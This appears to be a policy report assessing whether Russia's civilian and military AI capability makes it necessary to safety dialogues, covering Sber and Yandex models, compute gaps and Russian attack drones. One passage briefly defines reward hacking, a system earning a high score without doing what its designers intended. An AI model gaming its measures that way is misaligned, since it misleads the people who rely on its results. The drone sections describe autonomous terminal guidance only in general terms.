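# Does Russia's AI capability matter for safety dialogues? Analysts' assessments

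## What the dialogues are for, and how analysts first assessed Russia

Safety dialogues on artificial intelligence are official or unofficial talks between countries that aim to reduce the dangers of AI. Talks between governments are called track 1, talks between experts who do not represent governments are called track 2, and meetings that mix officials and outside experts are called track 1.5. Some dialogues concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Others concern autonomous weapons, or the use of AI in decisions about nuclear war. Organisers must decide which countries need to take part. The United States and China are easy choices, but Russia is harder because it is a nuclear power with a large military and, by most early accounts, a weak AI industry.

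Russia may matter little for the safety of frontier models but greatly for nuclear risk and for military autonomy, meaning weapons or military systems that can navigate, find targets or attack with little or no human direction. This argument is an inference from assessments published between 2019 and 2021 by CNA, an American research body that does much of its work for the US defence establishment, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Their analysts made most of the points behind it, but combining those points into a rule about who belongs in which talks is a further step that needs testing.

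### Three kinds of dialogue and one test

Negotiators who discuss frontier models want to influence how a handful of developers train their models, what they test them for, and when they hold them back. A country matters to such talks if it has such developers, or enough compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models) to have some soon. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) gives two reasons for bringing together experts from particular countries. Those countries are among the leaders in AI development, which gives them a special responsibility for its risks, and relations between them are strained, so cooperation takes more effort. The second reason clearly applies to Russia, but it is harder to argue that Russia is among the leaders in AI development.

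Inviting a country that is behind in AI also carries a risk. IAPS analysts worry that track 2 meetings could spread knowledge of how to build systems with offensive uses, and a country that is behind presumably has more to learn from such a meeting than to give away. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) argues that both the benefits and the security risks of cooperation vary by area.

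Talks on autonomous weapons instead concern how armed forces design and use weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, known at the UN as lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The countries that matter in these talks are those whose armies build, use or sell such weapons, and recognising a tank takes software far less advanced than a frontier model. Restraint is also hard to practise alone. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) pointed out in a paper on confidence-building measures for military AI that armed forces do not want to field worse equipment than their competitors and will generally pursue whatever might help them fight.

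Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on and order nuclear use. Talks about AI in that system try to control what happens inside a few governments, and any country with nuclear warheads qualifies for them, even if its AI is poor. CNAS's *The AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) accordingly treats the subject as a matter of American rivalry with both China and Russia. American and Russian experts had taken it up earlier. Stimson Center's *U.S.-Russia Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2022), a report on track 2 meetings held in 2020 and 2021, includes an annex by Vladimir Dvorkin on cruise missiles and autonomous nuclear weapon systems.

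Some weapons fall under two of these subjects. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian underwater drone with a nuclear warhead, is supposed to navigate by itself, so negotiators on autonomy and negotiators on nuclear weapons both have reason to ask about it.

Russia's importance to any kind of dialogue depends on whether an agreement would fail, or lose much of its value, without Russia. An agreement would fail if the other parties would not keep to it while Russia stayed outside. It would lose value if they kept to it but Russia was the source of much of the danger. If the United States and China agreed to test new frontier models for dangerous abilities before release, Russia's absence would matter only to the extent that Russian developers could build such models themselves. If the same two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, one of the world's largest nuclear arsenals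 would remain outside the agreement, whatever the state of Russian AI.

This is a stricter test than usefulness, since many talks might go better with Russians present but not need them. The test also doesn't measure whether Russia would sign an agreement or comply with it, since a country can be necessary to an agreement even when reaching one with it is impossible.

### The early case for including Russia

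Andrew Imbrie and Elsa Kania made that case in a 2019 CSET brief, *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers*. They feared that militaries would rush unsafe or untested systems into service to get ahead of one another, and that these systems could interact unpredictably and escalate a crisis by accident. They included Russia more for its weapons, such as Poseidon, and its leaders' declared ambitions than for the quality of its research. In a January 2020 CSET article, *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI*, they added that Russia was already experimenting with and fielding unmanned and potentially autonomous weapons, including on the battlefield in Syria.

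CSET analysts proposed that American, Chinese and Russian policymakers start modestly, by agreeing on definitions and being more open about how they design and deploy military AI. They recommended that Washington promote track 1.5 and track 2 talks on technical problems such as reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. They also recommended adding AI to the agenda of the existing US-Russia strategic dialogues on cyber security, nuclear issues and strategic stability. If all that worked, experts from the three countries could jointly study failsafe mechanisms and algorithms that supervise other algorithms. As a precedent, the analysts cited the permissive action link, a cryptographic lock against unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, which the United States developed and offered to share during the Cold War.

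The full brief discussed verification in more detail. *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers (Research Summary)* (Gupta, 2020) reports that the brief called for shared standards for testing military AI, which could help assess whether a system can distinguish military from civilian targets. The brief also proposed something like a revival of Open Skies for AI, referring to the treaty under which states allowed each other observation flights. Gupta described China and the United States as the two major forces in the use of AI for national security.

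Imbrie and Kania acknowledged the main objection, that helping a rival make its systems safer may also help it deploy them sooner. How serious this is depends on what the rival would otherwise do. Safety help speeds up deployment for an army that would otherwise wait for reliable equipment. It does so much less for an army that would deploy anyway, and it means fewer accidents for everyone nearby. For Russia, the seriousness of the objection therefore depends a good deal on how much the country cares about reliability when fielding weapons, but Imbrie and Kania left differences between countries on this point outside the scope of their brief.

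Their proposals get different results on the test. The United States and China could write definitions and testing standards by themselves and get most of the benefit. But addressing the worry about accidental escalation also requires Russia, because no understanding between the other two would cover an encounter between American and Russian machines.

### Counting papers

Konaev and Dunham (2020), in *Russian AI Research 2010 to 2018*, tried to gauge how good Russian AI research was by counting papers. They derived a working definition of AI research from a large repository of preprints and applied it automatically to Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scholarly literature. They kept English-language papers with at least one author at a Russian institution, and found 7,095 from 249 institutions. The same method gave 271,464 papers for the United States and 262,112 for China, 38 and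 37 times as many. The United States led Russia by 58 to 1 in machine learning, and China led Russia by 64 to 1 in computer vision, the field most relevant to finding targets with a camera.

Russian output grew more than sixfold over the period, partly in response to incentives. From 2013 the leading universities, many of them in a federal programme to lift Russia up the world rankings, set out to publish more in internationally indexed journals. So the growth partly reflects where Russians published, not only how much research they did.

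Konaev and Dunham acknowledged that a publication count is a poor measure of capability. Their method gives too little weight to companies, whose researchers have less reason to publish, and it misses whatever the state keeps secret. They also searched for the Russian terms for artificial intelligence and machine learning but found very little, possibly because the database does not index many Russian-language journals. Of the two most important companies, Yandex, the search engine firm, had 135 papers, while Sberbank, the state-owned bank now called Sber, had none, even though Konaev and Dunham considered it the pivotal commercial actor in Russian AI.

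Still, a gap of 38 to 1 is too wide for corrections of this kind to close. It is decent evidence that Russia was not among the leaders in basic research, but much weaker evidence about weapons. On weapons, Konaev and Dunham warned that Russia had not needed to be a "cyber superpower" to interfere in elections or wage information warfare in Ukraine and Syria.

Russia might make up for its thin AI research by working with China. In August 2021 Konaev, Imbrie and four colleagues at CSET published *Headline or Trend Line?*, which examined how much the two countries collaborated on AI beyond their official announcements. *Headline or Trend Line?* found little collaboration, though it grew each year. The CSET team counted 296 joint papers in English from 2010 to 2019, about 2 percent of Russia's AI output and less than 0.1 percent of China's. In the same data, Chinese researchers wrote nearly 129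 times as many papers with Americans as with Russians, and Russian researchers wrote about two and a half times as many with Americans as with Chinese colleagues.

Investment showed a similar pattern. From 2016 to 2019 the team counted $879 million of private AI investment between the two countries in 12 deals, plus five deals of undisclosed value. More than half of the total came in 2017. Most of the funding over the longer period to 2021 went from Russia to China, which gives little support to the expectation that Chinese capital would build up Russian AI. The team warned that two indicators cover only part of a broad relationship. By January 2025, CFR's *China-Russia Relations* (2025) reported that the two countries were strengthening their cooperation on AI. This cooperation matters for the test because a Russia that could get strong models from China would be harder to leave out of an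 agreement on how such models spread, even if it could not build them itself.

### CNA's survey of Russian AI

Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues published the fullest of the early assessments, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, in May 2021. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center commissioned it. Over a year of work, they read Russian-language open sources, from laws and official statements to military journals and product brochures, and put out more than twenty biweekly newsletters. They consulted CNA's own specialists on the technology but said that they were not writing a technical review, and that many of the people they quoted did not necessarily understand AI.

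Analysts found that the state led and largely funded Russia's AI industry. Sber drafted the government's AI roadmap, then its national strategy, then the federal project meant to carry out the strategy. The 2019 roadmap estimated that 392 billion roubles would be needed through 2024. By December 2020 the federal project's budget had fallen to 86.5 billion, of which 55 billion was to come from Sber. Yandex, which the Kremlin distrusted because it was private, played a secondary role. Private investment in AI was about $172.5 million in 2019. Edmonds and colleagues expected this arrangement to hurt innovation, since state-owned firms lack competitive pressure and companies used to subsidies tend to organise themselves around getting more of them.

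Russia was also short of IT staff, by between 500,000 and one million people according to one Russian official. Sber's chief executive, German Gref, thought that only 6,000 to 6,500 people in the country worked as AI developers, fewer than at a single Microsoft laboratory. Russian developers earned around a quarter of what their American counterparts did, which largely explains why so many left. Russia relied on American, Taiwanese and South Korean semiconductors to run its algorithms.

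Comparisons in dollars at market exchange rates put Russian military spending at roughly $60 billion, but its real purchasing power was more like $150-180 billion because Russian labour and materials are cheap. In their study, Edmonds and colleagues advised the same correction for spending on AI and autonomous systems, but only where the inputs are local. The correction may apply, at least in part, to a drone built in a Russian factory, but not to imported chips for training a large model. A budget that looks too small for frontier models could therefore still buy a fair amount of military autonomy.

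On the military side, Edmonds and colleagues found a broad consensus among Russian officers and officials that AI was essential to the future of the armed forces, along with an unresolved argument about how far machines should act without people. Later accounts commonly credit the study with a count of more than 150 AI-enabled military systems. The total is that large because the table at the end of the study lists any system that somebody had mentioned in connection with AI or autonomy, a rule the researchers chose to capture the breadth of Russian activity. Often the reporting consisted only of a claim that a system had "AI components". The table includes a drone for rescuing people from burning buildings and a logistics vehicle that Russian engineers had adapted from a Canadian design.

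The labels for each system's progress need the same care, because they come from announcements by manufacturers, military personnel and journalists. Most readers would also misunderstand "fielded prototype", which here means one of a limited number of prototypes still being tested. The POM-3 landmine has that label. According to the head of the institute that makes it, the mine can distinguish a soldier from a farmer by the vibration of their footsteps. The CNA team said that mines that respond to signatures are not new and that it was unclear what the AI contributed.

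This is acceptable in a study meant to map a field, but citing the total as a count of weapons in service is an error. For Russia, the total is probably much higher than the number in service, because the study judged the country good at prototypes and poor at serial production.

They reached a moderate overall verdict, warning against both dismissing Russia and expecting it to suddenly produce a decisive technology. They judged that Russia was in no position to make breakthroughs but could follow closely behind and benefit from those of others. When CNA presented the study on its website, it advised American policymakers that Russia may not be a primary driver of AI innovation but does prioritize investing in AI and exploiting advances in it.

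The study also comes closest to a source for the argument about who belongs in which talks. Edmonds and colleagues wrote that Russia did little of the basic research behind the internet yet became a leader in weaponising it, and that it likewise was no leader in AI research but had the potential to lead in "AI-weaponization". The analogy is only suggestive, because online influence campaigns need staff and an internet connection, while autonomous weapons need sensors, chips and mass production, and Edmonds and colleagues thought Russia's factories were weak. In the analogy's favour, most AI methods are public, so a country can adopt them without having invented them.

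### Interested witnesses

A footnote credits that analogy to Gregory Allen, then chief of strategy and communications at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had commissioned the study. The study's best-known judgment therefore came from an official of its sponsor. The Center's job was to bring AI into the American armed forces, and it had every reason to take rival programmes seriously. The study's tone is far from alarmist, and it carries the usual notice that it does not necessarily represent the sponsor's opinion, but a reader should not count Allen and CNA as two independent voices on this point.

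Russian sources also have interests that could lead them to overstate or understate the country's capability. Weapons makers want to impress. Rostec, the state arms conglomerate, claimed that its control system for robotic formations made combat systems three times as effective, and the defence ministry claimed that a heavy drone flying with a crewed fighter could replace entire squadrons. People in civilian AI often have more to gain from presenting their field as underfunded. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, which reported that Russia invested 350 times less in AI than China, houses an AI centre that the government selected for support. Sber, which named the sum that Russian AI supposedly needed, also had the leading role in spending it.

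The paper count misses companies, and the pleas for funding dwell on shortages, so both make Russia look weaker in civilian AI than it may have been. The list of military systems relies on announcements by people with something to sell, which makes Russia look stronger in military autonomy. These biases all favour the argument that Russia matters little for frontier models and greatly for weapons. That argument may still be right, because some of the evidence for it, such as Russia's dependence on foreign chips, does not come from sellers' claims. But all of these assessments predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Better evidence has to come from the models Russian developers have since released and the weapons Russian forces have since used.

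## Judging Russia's frontier models: Sber, Yandex and the computing gap

An outsider can judge a country's civilian AI by looking first at the models its companies have released and who actually built them, then at the compute and people behind them, and last at test scores, which are the easiest of these to inflate. In Russia, this mostly means looking at Sber and Yandex.

### Who built the models

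By July 2026, Sber had released its current flagship, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. According to Sber's model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, it has 432 billion parameters but uses only 28 billion for each token, or fragment of a word. This design, called a mixture of experts, makes a large model much cheaper to train and run. The previous flagship, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, was bigger, with 702 billion parameters, of which it used 36 billion per token.

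Sber presents its GigaChat models as its own work. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by the GigaChat team, describes models created from scratch, meaning that the developers started with random parameters instead of further training someone else's model. The team's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra Publicly Released* extends the claim to the new flagship's data, architecture, training method and infrastructure. But GigaChat 3.5 relies partly on Multi-head Latent Attention, a memory-saving technique that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. That fits CNA's expectation that Russia would follow closely behind other countries' breakthroughs.

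Yandex's record is more mixed. In September 2026 it released Alice AI Foundation LLM, which has 80 billion parameters in total. Only 3 billion are active, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026), although the article's opening mistakenly calls all 80 billion active. Yandex did not initialise the model with anyone else's weights, according to Darth Sahara's *Яндекс открыл 80-миллиардную языковую модель, обученную с нуля* (2026). But the release is an experimental base model, not a finished assistant. Yandex is using it to test design decisions for a future reasoning model, according to Открытые системы's *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026).

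Yandex built a different model, Alice AI LLM, for its Alice assistant. It has hundreds of billions of parameters. According to LLM Reference's catalogue entry *Alice AI Models by Yandex*, Yandex started from open-source weights, then ran full pretraining and fine-tuning on its own data. The weights were almost certainly foreign, since no Russian open-weight model of that size existed when the Alice AI family appeared in October 2025. So only Sber has shown that it can train a very large model from scratch.

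These claims of originality are more credible than most of what the two companies say, because both have published the weights of the models they call their own. Anyone can compare those weights with those of the foreign models the companies might have copied.

### Compute and people

Compute is harder to observe, but the size of a training run can be estimated. The usual rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

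Sber's earlier flagship, GigaChat 3 Ultra, has 36 billion active parameters and was trained on 14 trillion tokens, according to SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra*. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations. Yandex trained Alice AI Foundation LLM on 18 trillion tokens, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026), which works out at about 3 × 10^23 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, released in March 2023. Sber's run was therefore about a seventh the size of GPT-4's, and Yandex's about a sixtieth.

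Yandex's own history also points to a computing gap. It trained YaLM-100B, released in June 2022, for 65 days on 800 Nvidia A100 chips, according to the cloud company immers.cloud. If the chips ran at a third of their rated speed, training took about 5 × 10^23 operations, the same order of magnitude as for the model Yandex released four years later. The newer model is surely much better for a similar amount of computing, and because it is a test bed, it may not reflect all the computing Yandex could use. Still, a company with plentiful chips would usually choose to show a model trained with more.

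These estimates cover only the final pretraining run, not later training or the trial runs before it. Gref, Sber's chief executive, thinks Russia falls behind in the trial runs. He argued in September 2026 that Chinese developers have enough compute to run many experiments in parallel, so they find good architectures and training methods sooner, as Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026) reported.

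Two Kremlin proposals address bottlenecks in electricity and data centres. Both would help, but neither specifies where Russia would get advanced chips. Vladimir Putin said in November 2025 that growth in nuclear energy would let Russia keep expanding its AI computing, according to NEI Magazine's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*. A year later, he asked for public-private partnerships to build data centres quickly, as Коммерсантъ's *Путин* (2026) reported.

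Experts cited in a March 2025 Business Insider article added a lack of innovation, a weak private sector and the war in Ukraine to the staff shortage that CNA's analysts had described. Sber's GigaChat MAX was trailing American and Chinese models at the time, according to CSET's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance, Russia’s leading model* (2025). But Anton Frolov, who runs generative AI at Sber, told the state news site Vesti that his team could compete with the best research teams in the world, according to Фещук's *В Сбербанке сообщили о темпах и основных векторах развития ИИ-моделей в России* (2026).

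The released work gives Frolov some support. Between GigaChat 3.1 and 3.5, his team made the flagship about 40 percent smaller, redesigned its attention layers, and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 8.6 to 42.6 percent. This is evidence of one good team, but the American and Chinese industries have many.

### Scores, nearly all from the developers

In Sber's own testing, GigaChat 3.5 Ultra averaged 60.1 across fifteen tests, close to DeepSeek V3.2's 61.0. GigaChat was ahead on Russian factual questions (81.0 against 78.3) and slightly behind at fixing bugs (42.6 against 44.8). On Terminal-Bench 2, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, it scored 13.5 against DeepSeek's 29.2. This result matters most for frontier talks because much of what worries negotiators, such as autonomous hacking, requires a model to work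 alone for a long time.

Sber also chose a convenient opponent for its finished chat model. The only DeepSeek model it compared it with was V3.2, although DeepSeek V4 Flash already existed and Sber used its base version in other comparisons on the same model card. Another language model judged Sber's headline result against OpenAI, a 68.7 percent win rate over GPT-5. DeepSeek V3.2 beat GPT-5 about as often in similar contests on the card, so such wins seem to reflect the contest format more than GigaChat's ability.

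DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025. So when GigaChat came out, it was about seven months behind China on Sber's average and further behind on Terminal-Bench.

Yandex is no less selective. In May 2026 it announced that Alice AI LLM Flash beat GPT-5.4 mini in 56 percent of cases on business tasks, but GPT-5.4 mini is OpenAI's small, cheap model, not its best. www1.ru's *Yandex challenges GPT* (2026) advertises the Yandex model in its headline as five times cheaper than Western counterparts, but the article compares the cost with "previous solutions". For Alice AI Foundation LLM, Yandex wrote two new tests of knowledge relevant to Russian speakers. It built one from anonymised questions people had asked Alice, so that test favours the company that knows Alice's users best.

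Yandex published both tests. An outside evaluator could run them, and many harder ones, on the open-weight Russian models without needing permission. The results would be more informative than Sber's and Yandex's claims about themselves.

### What Sber and Yandex say about the lag

In this report, a country's lag is the number of months since the leading countries first had models as good as its current best. Sber and Yandex both admit to a lag, though Sber's account changed over 2026.

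| Date (2026) | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | Gref, Sber | Russia is among the top five countries in AI, and its gap to the leaders is shrinking |
| September | Gref, Sber | Russian models are about six months behind China's, and he fears the lag will persist |
| 29 September | Alexander Krainov, Yandex | Unequal access to compute will set Russia back |
| 9 October | Frolov, Sber | Russia is about six months behind China and perhaps twelve behind the best American models, mainly for want of chips |

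Gref made the June claim, reported in BFM.ru's *Греф* (2026), at the St Petersburg economic forum, where Russian companies and officials try to attract investors. A place in the top five is good advertising there, but it could be almost any distance behind first place.

Gref spoke in September at Sber's own technology conference. Говорит Москва's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* also quotes Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of Putin's administration, who argued that adding parameters runs into limits and that how a model is used matters more. Gref had good reason to persuade a Kremlin official otherwise. He also said that Russian models are no worse than Chinese ones in other respects, which implies that compute is the only thing left to buy.

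Krainov, Yandex's director of AI development, has a similar interest, since his company needs the same chips. BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»: неравный доступ к вычислительным мощностям спровоцирует* (2026) reports his warning about unequal access to computing power and says participants at the same security conference agreed that the gap would widen. Gref was there too, and BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reports that Krainov agreed with him about how hard it is to develop AI in Russia.

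Frolov's explanation protects Sber's reputation, because he blamed the lag on Americans who had in effect monopolised advanced chips. He also saw an advantage in the lag, saying that developers who follow can optimise and spend far less, and he put Sber's saving at perhaps a hundredfold. Some of that saving must come simply from following, because others have already paid for the failed experiments.

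Gref put China about as far behind the United States as Russia is behind China, so his figures also add up to twelve months. His agreement with Frolov is weak confirmation because both men work for Sber. Admissions of weakness are usually more credible than boasts, but these also serve as requests for hardware. The figures of six and twelve months are best read as Sber's estimates for ordinary use, and they are probably too low for long autonomous tasks. If American laboratories have stronger models they haven't released, the lag is longer still.

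### What a year's lag amounts to

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reported in November that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. A country that follows the same curve *L* months later would have a horizon of

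27 × 2^(−*L*/3.6) hours.

The leading models could finish a job of more than three working days. A model twelve months behind is 3.3 doublings behind, a factor of ten, and could finish a job of about 2.7 hours. A six-month lag is a factor of about three, which reduces the job length to 8.5 hours.

The calculation only translates Frolov's estimate into tasks using METR's figures, which are not measurements of Russian models. It assumes that Russian developers are moving along the same curve, and GigaChat's Terminal-Bench score suggests that they may be lower on it.

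The faster AI progresses, the larger the gap in ability that the same lag produces. At the seven-month doubling time that METR reported in March 2025, a model twelve months behind would have managed tasks about a third as long as the leaders could, compared with a tenth at the faster pace. Frolov called Russia's lag "not fatal". He may be right for Sber's customers, since a bank can do a great deal with last year's AI, but a tenfold difference is large for a negotiator worried about what the newest models can do.

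### Whether a laggard still needs a seat

If Russian models are that far behind, Russia's absence would do little harm to an agreement on testing new frontier models. Anyone making one of the three serious replies has to show that talks would help more than security measures would.

A country that lags in AI still reaches today's dangerous capabilities soon enough. On Frolov's figures, Russian developers would match the best American models of November 2026 by about November 2027. How much this matters depends on what the United States and China agree to. If they agree to test models before release so that defenders have time to repair vulnerable software, a year's warning is valuable and Russia's absence does little harm. If they agree never to release some capability, the agreement loses much of its value once Sber publishes a model that has it.

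The reply is a strong argument against an agreement of that second sort, but it assumes the lag is fixed. Sber keeps up partly by using methods that foreign companies publish, and Yandex started its main model from open weights. If American and Chinese developers published less, the lag would probably grow. The two leading countries can therefore gain time without Russia's consent, but not indefinitely, and a permanent ban would eventually require that consent.

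Another reply is that Russia doesn't have to build a strong model if it can download or steal one. It already downloads them. Yandex's *Common instance models*, which lists models on the company's cloud, includes DeepSeek V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and Yandex also advertises OpenAI's open models there. Chip shortages are less of an obstacle to running a model than to training one. Sber's instructions for running GigaChat 3.5 spread all 432 billion parameters over eight chips, so a thief with one well-equipped server could use a model of that size, though not offer it to millions of people.

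Including Russia in safety dialogues would do little to stop dangerous models from spreading through published weights or theft. The developers who publish weights decide what anyone can download, and they are mostly Chinese and American. Preventing theft requires better security at the laboratories, because a Russian promise not to steal would be almost impossible to verify. Russia would become necessary to an agreement on how models spread if its companies began distributing dangerous models that others had agreed to withhold. Sber treats open models as an instrument of influence on the world market, according to Ведомости's *Сбербанк назвал открытые ИИ-модели инструментом влияния на мировой рынок* (2026). Its influence looks small so far, as the main version of GigaChat 3.5 Ultra had 1,308 downloads in a month.

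The last reply is that Russia could sabotage a rival's AI project without good AI of its own. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage a rival's project to build AI that could dominate them, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. They called the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction". Such sabotage requires hackers, spies and missiles, and Russia has all of them.

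Data centres are already targets in wartime. Ведомости reported on 9 October 2026 that a drone attack had damaged a Yandex data centre in Kaluga. A strike by one nuclear power on another's data centres would be far more serious. The proposal shows that Russia could threaten such a strike, but not that it plans to.

Of the three replies, this one is the strongest argument for talking to Russia. Better security can stop many hackers but not a missile, so governments would have to agree on what they would treat as an intolerable AI project and what they would do about it. That conversation is closer to arms control than to model testing, though, and officials who handle strategic stability could hold it without admitting Russian engineers to meetings about how to evaluate a frontier model.

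### Russia's place in frontier talks

The main forums have mostly gone ahead without Russia. Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union signed the declaration at Britain's Bletchley Park summit on frontier AI in November 2023, but Russia did not. It also did not sign the joint statements at the next two summits, in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 is narrower. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Those gaps are more urgent problems for the agreement than Russia.

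Britain's plan is different because it would include Russia automatically. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. The G20 adopts its declarations by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block or water down a joint text regardless of how capable GigaChat is. Britain could avoid this by opening the compact to any country that wants to sign, but the agreement would then be less universal.

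Putin's speech at Sber's AI Journey conference on 26 November 2026 makes it fairly clear what Russia would want from such a text. He said that Russia must itself control the safety, quality and behaviour of its sovereign models. He seems to have used "safety" to mean mainly safety from foreigners. Коммерсантъ quotes him warning that outsiders could press a button and stop everything working, or secretly use software for their own ends, and that models could instil foreign values in millions of people. Sovereignty was also his theme a year earlier, when he called for a national task force on Russian-made generative models (Bryanski, 2025, *Russia's Putin calls for national AI task force*).

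Moscow has also looked for forums where it has more influence. Бурков reports in *Искусственный интеллект в России, международный форсайт, Альянс БРИКС по развитию ИИ* that Putin earlier announced an alliance for AI development among the BRICS countries.

Russia could still sign on to general principles. Lenta.ru's *Путин предупредил о связанных с искусственным интеллектом рисках* (2026) reported that Putin also called for taking AI's possible risks into account in the November speech, and he could promise human oversight without giving up much. Sber sounds less worried. A headline beside Фещук's article reports its confidence that people in the United States exaggerate how far AI oversteps its tasks. Independent checks would be the hard part of the Manchester Compact, since a government that insists on controlling the safety of its own models is unlikely to let foreigners inspect them.

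## Judging Russia's military autonomy

A drone that can hit a moving truck after losing contact with its pilot needs very little AI compared with GigaChat. It has to follow one object in a video and steer towards it. A small vision model can do that on a cheap processor if its developers have the right training footage. A much bigger model would be of little use because jamming cuts drones off from remote servers, so all the computing has to happen on a board light enough to fly.

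Russia's V2U attack drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a free vision model. The largest of the model's five standard versions has about 87 million parameters, roughly a five-thousandth as many as GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. Ultralytics, its developer, says a single Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, can train that version in eight days. The chip shortage that holds Sber back is therefore a much smaller obstacle to training models like this.

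Combat experience and factories matter more. An army at war collects footage of real targets in mud, snow and camouflage every day, and it quickly learns which designs fail. FPRI's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes a pattern in which Ukraine typically innovates first, then Russia copies the advance and scales it up.

### One drone from launch to impact

The Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone made of foam and plywood, illustrates this kind of autonomy. Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how it attacks.

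A crew launches the drone towards an area that may be 30 to 40 kilometres away, or up to 80 for the later Molniya-2. The operator flies it by its camera feed, chooses a target and locks on. The software then tracks the target as a moving shape that contrasts with its background, and corrects the flight path to stay on it. If jamming breaks the radio link, the drone still attacks without further instructions.

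A person still decides whether to launch, where to search and what to hit, and the software only steers the final approach. It does not classify its target, so it cannot tell an armoured vehicle from an ambulance. The main safeguard is the operator's judgement when locking on, and nobody can call off the attack once the link to the operator is lost.

This autonomy is modest but widespread. According to Bondar, all mass-produced versions of the Molniya come with basic AI functions.

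### Bondar's evidence

Bondar used only open sources: Russian policy documents, official statements, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian military personnel and foreign specialists on the Russian army. The channels, where engineers and volunteers discuss jamming and missing parts, are better evidence than the manufacturers' announcements that CNA used for its 2021 count of systems. But much of the evidence about captured drones comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in stressing both the danger they pose and the Western chips they contain.

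The study came from CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center. Gregory Allen, the source of CNA's earlier remark about weaponising AI, was the center's director in May 2025, according to the transcript of CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025). The study's battlefield evidence, however, is new and doesn't depend on him.

Bondar found that unmanned systems and AI are among the top priorities at every level of state planning. A draft strategy projects production of about 130,000 drones a year by 2030 and demand for nearly a million specialists. These are targets, and many are officially civilian, but Bondar infers that the results will reach the armed forces, a reasonable inference in a war economy. The armament programme is secret, but in June 2025 Vladimir Putin ordered that the new one focus on integrating advanced technology, especially AI. A draft law on AI published in March 2026 exempts defence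 and security entirely.

Bondar also wrote that Russia adapts foreign open-weight models instead of developing large ones from scratch, overlooking Sber's work. The mistake matters little for drones, which do not carry models that large.

Civilian engineers and volunteers built the Molniya drone in garages, and the government paid to expand production only after reports of its use at the front began in May 2024. Kronshtadt, by contrast, relies on government contracts. In 2021 it presented a large drone that would command a swarm of up to ten small ones. CSIS found no public evidence that anyone has fielded such a swarm, and the Ukrainian soldiers it spoke to could not confirm one either. By August 2025 industry observers increasingly thought that Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy.

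ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet attack drone, sells to both military and civilian customers. A Lancet operator described an AI function called "Ira" that takes over in the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA uses on civilian drones for jobs such as inspecting energy infrastructure, and concluded that the two are probably the same, which would mean that civilian customers help pay for the Lancet's vision software.

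Russian combat units pass on methods that work. Project Archangel, a volunteer network founded in 2022, has trained thousands of drone operators in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. The defence ministry partly modelled its Rubicon centre, set up in August 2024, on such groups. Rubicon is an elite drone unit and a school, and its operators fight and teach at the front. In 2025 it became the flagship of a new branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces. These efforts narrowed Ukraine's lead that year, but FPRI judged that they produced no decisive breakthrough.

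Overall, Bondar found gradual movement towards autonomous decisions at the "tactical edge", meaning in individual weapons at the front rather than across the whole chain of command. The V2U is the most advanced case. Bondar writes in the summary that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat, which stops short of confirming it.

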